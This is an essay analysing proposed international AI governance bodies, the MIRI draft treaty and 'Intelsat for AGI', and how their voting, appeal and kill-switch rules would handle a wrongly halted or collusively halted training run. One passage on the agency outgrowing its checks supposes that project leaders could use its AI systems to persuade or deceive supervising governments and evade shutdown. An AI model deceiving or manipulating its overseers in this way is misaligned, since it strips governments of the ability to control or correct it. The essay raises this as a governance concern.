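Some leading AI developers have asked for an international body. In June 2026 OpenAI called for one that could coordinate a slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic also favoured having the option to slow or briefly pause AI research, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. A month earlier, an OpenAI executive supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*.

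In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that it would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules. Cutting off access would be a strong sanction against a country that depended on American models. A country that lost access by mistake would need somewhere to appeal.

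Governments might be tempted to agree on such a body's tasks first and its checks later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft treaty, takes a similar approach. It sets limits on training and obliges governments to negotiate afterwards over an agency that could change those limits. Countries would accept the limits before knowing who would control them.

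### A wrongly halted training run

Suppose a Brazilian company has permission to train a large model, and Brazil has no seat on the agency's governing body. Halfway through training, the agency's staff misread a test, conclude that the model could help design a biological weapon, and order the company to stop. The table shows what would happen next under the MIRI draft and under Intelsat for AGI.

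| Question | MIRI draft | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who else must learn of the halt? | The United States and China | Nobody |
| Who can complain? | Brazil's government, to the Council | Nobody has a formal right to |
| Who can reverse the halt? | The technical body, the United States or China | The United States alone, or two-thirds of the votes if the halt counts as enforcement |
| How fast? | Possibly within a day, but with no deadline | No deadline |
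| Who bears the cost? | The company | The company |

The MIRI draft's one clear advantage is that Brazil needs to persuade only one of the two rival Council members to lift the halt, because either can veto the technical body's decisions. However, neither has to listen to Brazil. The 36-hour and five-day deadlines apply to a government accused of a breach, so they may not bind the technical body. The company has no right to complain, and neither the article on training nor the one on disputes offers compensation.

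The loss might be modest because the MIRI draft allows only fairly small runs. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a run of 10²³ operations would take about a week on 160 Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost around $5 million in 2025. A month's halt would leave those chips idle for about four times the length of the run. That could ruin a start-up, though not a large developer.

Under Intelsat for AGI, the run would be at least 10,000 times as large, because Brazil would need permission only above 10²⁷ operations. The project would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be building AGI itself while deciding whether outsiders could train a possible competitor. The United States could arguably withdraw permission alone, since permission for outside training is not on the list of major decisions. But enforcement is on the list, so Brazil could argue that a halt needs two-thirds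 of the votes.

If the company ignored the order, the project could declare that Brazil was no longer in good standing and exclude it from AI-related trade. That would take a two-thirds majority, as would restoring Brazil's standing after the mistake was discovered. Two-thirds of founders must agree, so four founders could keep Brazil shut out. The kill switches would not help either, since they can stop the project's own data centres but cannot restart a run in Brazil.

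The agency's own technical staff would probably be the first to notice the misread test. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes checks for a project run by the US government alone, but one of them would be useful here. Staff could raise a safety concern through a channel that had to resolve it, and a representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous. An international agency could open the same channel to staff who believed a halt was wrong.

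### If the leading members collude

Now suppose the staff made no mistake, and the leading members stopped the run because the Brazilian company was becoming a serious competitor.

Under the MIRI draft, neither the United States nor China would use its veto. Brazil could complain only to the Council, whose members had arranged the halt. A Director-General who objected could lose the job, and other governments could not amend the agreement. The draft protects whistleblowers who report violations, but its examples are offences by developers or governments, such as hidden chips and secret training. An employee who exposed a dishonest halt could therefore not be sure of protection. Brazil could leave after a year, but it would have to give up the chips that the company needed.

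The drafters expect that other powerful states may join the Council. Adding India and the European Union, for example, would make collusion harder, because any one of four members could lift a halt. But each new member could also veto a halt that its own developers deserved. The draft could avoid this trade-off by barring Council members from voting on their own developers and letting any other member send a halt to independent judges.

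Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States could make ordinary decisions without any partners. The nine founders would together hold 67% of the equity, just enough to outvote everyone else on a major decision. A single founder that refused to take part could tell Brazil what had happened and perhaps threaten to use its kill switch. But few governments would take such a drastic step, and risk their place in the project, to defend one foreign company.

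### Whether the agency would outgrow its checks

Critics can argue that no voting rule would restrain a body that controlled the strongest AI. Governments discipline international organizations by voting and withholding money, and as a last resort they can take back the buildings. But a project that sold AGI services might not need its members' money. Its AI systems could analyze its work far better than any auditor, and its leaders might use them to persuade or deceive the governments that were supposed to supervise them. Governments could then close the project by vote only if its leaders chose to comply.

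Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their agreement would enable authoritarian rule. They accept that governments could abuse the power to concentrate chips, monitor training and track researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving control with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". They say a ban would give governments time to create better institutions. They also suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control among several countries and requiring transparency.

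This is a good defence of a ban, although the estimate of one to ten people is a judgement rather than a calculation. The MIRI agency would not own a superintelligence, and it would depend on the United States and China to enforce its orders. Its surveillance powers could still last for decades under two governments that the rest of the world cannot remove. One possible condition for ending the ban is the creation of a globally monitored project to develop AI, and the critics' objection would then apply in full.

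The defence works less well for Intelsat for AGI, which is meant to build superintelligence itself. MacAskill counts the concentration of power among his main hesitations about the project when he compares it with well-regulated private development, which is a harder comparison than the one with unregulated companies. If several companies competed under strong regulators, none would have sole control of the best AI, although they might cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

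Bostrom would keep the company and the government separate so that each could restrain the other, which he calls "a kind of dual veto". This is safer than giving both roles to one organization, as long as the company and the government don't start working together. The philosopher Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for a citizens' assembly that would be independent of governments and developers and reflect the diversity of humanity. Such an assembly could speak for people who have no seat or shares, but governments would still have to enforce its decisions.

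An agency with the power to halt other people's training runs should not build the strongest AI itself. If governments build it jointly anyway, they need to use their checks before the project succeeds. The proposed Intelsat for AGI would sell shares in stages to pay for successive training runs. While the project still needed their money, its members could make each stage conditional on an outside audit and a new two-thirds vote of the founders.
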